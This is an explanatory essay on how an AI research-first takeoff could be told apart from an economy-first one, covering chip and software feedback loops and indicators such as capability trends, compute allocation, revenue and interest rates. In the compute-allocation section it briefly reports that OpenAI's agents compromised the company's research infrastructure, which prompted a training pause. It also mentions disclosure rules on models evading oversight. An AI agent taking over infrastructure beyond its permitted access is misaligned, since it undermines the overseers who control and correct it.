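Chips connect the two pools, because designing them is research and making them is production. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for Forethought, treats these as two feedback loops alongside the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

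They expect AI to take over software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Chip researchers often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, so there is less data to train on. Their experiments are also physical. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

The delays get longer in the same order. Training a new model takes about three months. Factories can start making some new chip designs within weeks, but replacing the existing chips takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Building a new factory takes several years.

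Each later loop adds to the ones before it, which gives three kinds of acceleration.

| Kind of acceleration | Work AI has taken over | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps getting faster | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train new models | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to make new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
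| Full-stack | Both kinds of research and all the work of making chips | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the percentages don't account for human obstacles such as regulation. The figure for full-stack acceleration is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials don't run short, and any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling faster.

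A research-first takeoff could produce either of the first two kinds, since the Full Takeoff Model counts chip design as research. A full-stack acceleration also requires automating part of the economy pool, along with physical labour that neither pool includes, but only in the industries that supply chips and power. Robots could be building chip factories while people still did most of the nursing and teaching.

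Economy-first has no row of its own because Davidson and colleagues expect software to come first. The closest match is a version of full-stack acceleration in which chip production expands rapidly while people still do most of the research. Revenue from AI could start that expansion before robots do. For example, an AI that drafts contracts can bring in money to pay people to build a factory, even though it can't build one itself. The three loops don't include the revenue from AI, so they leave out this part of the investment loop.

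Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip research are not enough on their own, and a full-stack acceleration begins at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024. In the bumpy one, software improves quickly but slows after about a thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for more chips and factories. The rapid one is the only scenario in which AI research produces most of the progress before industry has to catch up. Software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips.

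### When investors pay before the economy does

The spending figures suggest a mixed case, in which investors finance a research-first takeoff before AI has automated much of the economy. Companies buy chips with borrowed money and with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. AI companies use some of the chips for research, and investors keep funding them in the hope that AI will automate other work later. Physical compute can then grow as quickly as in an economy-first takeoff.

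Investors might have to wait years for AI revenue to catch up with spending. Suppose revenue starts at a fifth of spending, roughly Microsoft's ratio, and triples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2025. If spending doubles every year, revenue catches up after about four years. If spending grows by only 50% a year, it takes a little over two. Covering the costs of running the AI as well would take longer. Davidson expects takeoff to last three years, so much of it could happen before revenue caught up.

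This path's weakness is that investors may lose patience first. In the worked example, software growth in the research-first case fell by three quarters if physical compute stopped growing, so a stock-market crash could slow research just when AI was doing most of it. Existing chips would keep running and signed leases would keep some construction going, but companies short of cash would probably move chips from research to serving customers.

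A crash before the software loop could sustain itself would slow research until revenue or new investors paid for more chips. If the crash came later, software could keep improving on the chips already installed, and better software would make each chip more valuable to customers.

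## How to tell a research-first takeoff from an economy-first one

A research-first takeoff should show up first inside AI companies. Their software would improve faster than the supply of chips can explain, and more computing power would go to AI that does research. An economy-first takeoff should show up in sales, then in jobs and output, while people still do most of the research. Rising spending on chips doesn't distinguish the two, because investors can finance a research-first takeoff long before AI earns the money back.

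### Christiano's test and Kokotajlo's objection

The best-known test of takeoff speed is Paul Christiano's, quoted in an AI Impacts study of historical precedents. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes 23 years.

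Suppose growth in successive years is 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and then 100%. Output more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth is instead 4%, 6%, 12%, 40% and then 100%, output rises by only 73% before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. The earlier systems might raise growth to 50% a year. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. Davidson's 2023 simulations gave a 74% chance of a slow takeoff, but they didn't include a lag between developing AI and deploying it. If that lag shortens as AI improves, a takeoff could look slow inside AI companies and still count as fast.

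Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, objected to this use of output in the 2020 post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that what matters most is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. That point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thinks it will probably come before. Christiano regards output as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages.

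Whether GDP gives early warning of a takeoff depends largely on the order of automation. In an economy-first takeoff, firms use each generation of AI widely, so output should rise before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. In a research-first takeoff, the most capable systems may spend months improving their successors while output barely rises. GDP therefore gives less warning in a research-first takeoff, even though AI's abilities change faster. Even in Davidson's simulations, output was growing far more slowly than software efficiency five years before full automation.

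Small early effects on GDP are also hard to measure. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value created by chip designers without factories, mainly Nvidia. An early boost to growth from AI could easily be smaller than this error.

### Capability and efficiency trends

Benchmark scores should react much sooner. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. A strengthening software loop should make the overall top score rise faster over time, but it was still rising at a steady rate through the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's internal index also shows a steady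 rise, whereas METR found a clear acceleration at Anthropic.

One way to detect a bend in the trend of scores is to fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to those after it, then divide the second slope by the first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The ratio of Epoch AI's two slopes is 2.3. But that acceleration began in 2024, when AI did very little research, so a single new training method can produce a bend as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-check answers.

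Extra computing power is a bigger source of confusion, because it raises scores without any improvement in software. A rough calculation can separate the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* equates 6.5 index points with a 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency. If the same rise in physical compute adds as many points, 14 points a year means effective compute grows about 8.6-fold annually, a continuous rate of 2.15. Subtracting the continuous growth rate of physical compute gives the growth rate of software efficiency.

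Software's share of the growth in effective compute depends heavily on which growth rate for compute is right. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Software's share would be 36% if training compute grew fourfold a year and 57% if it grew 2.5-fold. In the worked example, the share was 40% in the economy-first case, 60% when AI automated both pools together and 80% in the research-first case. The index trend is therefore compatible with the economy-first case and with AI automating both pools together, and errors in the conversion could widen the range.

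Even after a correct subtraction, a company that only made its training runs bigger would appear to have found a better algorithm, because some algorithms work much better at larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

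The cost of reaching a fixed score is another measure of efficiency. In September, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost falls about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives the fall as about 47% a quarter since 2023. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall.

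Estimates of how fast the cost of a given level of AI performance falls vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Cheaper chips and price competition also lower the cost, and both could happen in either kind of takeoff. A fall that kept getting faster would be stronger evidence of a research-first takeoff than a fast but steady one.

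Buyers may not pay less per task even when tokens get cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices to build a price index adjusted for model quality, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew at least as fast as the price per token fell. Excluding benchmarks that models may have seen in training changed the yearly figure by 0.49 log points but left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Roodman's measure is closer to what matters for the software loop, which depends on lowering the cost of reaching a given ability, while Zhu's price per task matters more for how quickly other firms can afford to automate.

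### Where companies use their computing power

A company that expects its own AI to speed up research has a reason to give that AI more chips. The share of computing power going to experiments and internal agents should therefore rise in a research-first takeoff, while the share going to customers should rise in an economy-first one. This shift could be visible before models improve, but outsiders rarely see the figures.

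Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, about 60% of its computing costs, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and its revenue was running at about $16 billion a quarter. For research to keep its 60% share of spending, the cost of serving customers would have to fall from 60% of revenue in 2025 to a quarter. This is possible, because the cost of running models has fallen quickly, but it seems more likely that a larger share of spending is going to serving customers.

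In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and that the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Epoch AI found in October that this spending was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI also reported that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, up from less than one before June.

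Researchers' use of AI at OpenAI probably started as a small share of the total. If 2,000 researchers each used an average of $2,000 worth a day, they would use about $1 billion worth a year, or 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue of over $40 billion. If that doubled every month, it would match revenue in under six months. The chip supply grows far too slowly for that unless OpenAI takes computing power from customers or other research. Taking a large amount from customers would be strong evidence that OpenAI is putting research first.

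Monitoring only the most advanced model would be misleading. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of possible hacking abilities. The computing power used for one type of Astra training fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

A related sign is how far a company's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. Research-first companies might keep their best AI to themselves for months, while economy-first companies would want to sell it quickly. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July and selling GPT-6 Astra by early September, so insiders were ahead by about seven weeks, or longer if they had access before 20 July. Willison (2026) guesses that researchers' AI spending jumped in late July because they had access to this model. If so, spending records could reveal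 an unreleased model. Safety work can also lengthen the gap. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

### Revenue, jobs and interest rates

In a research-first takeoff, AI's abilities should rise faster than its revenue, either because AI companies keep scarce chips for their own use or because the new abilities are mostly useful for research. The recent record looks more like an economy-first takeoff. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. That revenue grew at an annualized rate of 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold in 2026, while the best score on the public capabilities index rose in a straight line.

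You and Bye distinguish revenue that comes from better AI from revenue that comes from more people adopting existing AI. The jump in 2026 may be temporary, since it followed the release of the first coding agents good enough for many customers. OpenAI's growth also jumped after ChatGPT launched, then slowed. The combined revenue figure is also inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If revenue kept rising during a long pause in model releases, that would suggest wider adoption.

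AI models with high capability scores can't necessarily replace staff. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest capability scores. If AI sales kept growing quickly while models failed such tests, customers would probably be buying AI more to help their staff than to replace them.

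Hiring at AI companies is a late sign and hard to interpret. AI that does part of a researcher's job can make the rest of the job more valuable, so Chan and colleagues expect that headcount could stay high or even grow until AI takes over the last bottlenecks. Hiring might therefore increase early in a research-first takeoff and later stop suddenly. Anthropic has hired a smaller share of junior technical staff, but funding and changes in strategy also affect hiring. Outsiders can follow hiring through Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which links to a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI.

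An economy-first takeoff should reduce hiring in many office occupations while AI companies still compete for researchers. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers fits this prediction, but a weak job market could explain part of it.

Interest rates could in principle move before output does, because they depend on what people expect. A standard rule in economics is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

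where θ measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would lift the rate from 3% to 11%. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms want to borrow more to invest.

An economy-first takeoff should raise long-term interest rates gradually as AI's effects become visible and firms borrow to build. In a research-first takeoff, rates might stay flat until investors learned what AI companies had built, then jump. But inflation, government borrowing and central banks also move rates. US rates had already peaked while the hiring gap was still widening, which doesn't support the idea that investors expect explosive growth soon.

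### Measuring research automation directly

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for research automation and its effects. Some come from experiments, such as comparing people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others come from staff surveys or from company records of headcount, computing power and the actions AI may take without approval. Chan and colleagues also propose software that uses AI to record how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation.

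Another metric is computing costs as a share of all R&D spending, which should rise as AI replaces researchers. Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion. Even if everything except the cost of serving customers counts as R&D, computing power made up at least 59% of R&D spending. A higher share next year could be due to more automation, but it could also be due to bigger training runs or more expensive chips.

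Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, and they can miss the most important step. If AI does everything except choose the research direction, automating that last task might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the totals. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Growth in planning would be more informative than another rise in code. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

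The law requires companies to disclose little of this information. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used for training. By their account, neither law requires companies to publish how they split computing power between research and customers. They consider that split highly sensitive and suggest that companies report it to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry totals made public.

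OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Publication alone wouldn't determine how to respond to worrying results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that companies reporting such metrics have not proposed values at which they would limit automation.

### The signs and their readings in late 2026

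| Sign | Research-first prediction | Economy-first prediction | When it would show | Other possible causes | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Bends upwards without faster growth in compute | Rises roughly in step with compute | Early | New training methods, more compute, tuning to benchmarks | Up 14 points a year in a straight line to summer 2026; faster at Anthropic |
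| Software's share of effective compute growth | About 80% | About 40% | Early | Algorithms that work better at larger scale | Very roughly 36–57% |
| Cost of a given score | Falls faster and faster | Falls steadily | Early | Cheaper chips, competition | Down about 13-fold a year (September); price per completed task flat |
| Split of company compute | Moves towards research | Moves towards customers | Early, but mostly hidden | Investor pressure, safety limits | Anthropic 60% research in 2025, probably less now; OpenAI's internal agent use doubling monthly (October) |
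| Lead of internal over released models | Grows to many months | Stays short | Early, but mostly hidden | Safety work, shortage of chips | About seven weeks or more for GPT-6 Astra (September) |
| Revenue against ability | Revenue lags | Revenue keeps pace or pulls ahead | Midway | Wider adoption, accounting rules | Revenue growth speeding up, ability rising steadily (August) |
| Hiring at AI companies | Rises, then stops | Keeps rising | Late | Funding, change of strategy | Smaller share of junior technical hires at Anthropic (2026) |
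| Hiring elsewhere | Little change until late | Falls across many office jobs | Midway | Weak job market | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs down 19% relative to other jobs (June) |
| Productivity and GDP | Flat, then a sudden rise | Rise over several years | Late | Investment booms, measurement errors | World growth still about 3% a year |
| Long-term real interest rates | Flat, then a jump | Gradual rise | Possibly early | Inflation, public debt, central banks | No clear sign; US rates past their peak |

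Faster progress from more compute is the most ambiguous sign, because both kinds of takeoff can produce it. Companies buy the chips with revenue in an economy-first takeoff, and can buy them with investors' money in a research-first one. A rise in both capability scores and chip purchases is therefore weak evidence about which tasks AI is automating.

A slowdown in chip supply would help to tell the two apart. In the worked example, stopping the growth of physical compute cuts software growth by three quarters in the research-first case and by half in the economy-first case, so a sharp drop would not prove that AI had been doing little of the research. Software growth would have to hold steady or speed up without more chips or people to show that the loop was sustaining itself.
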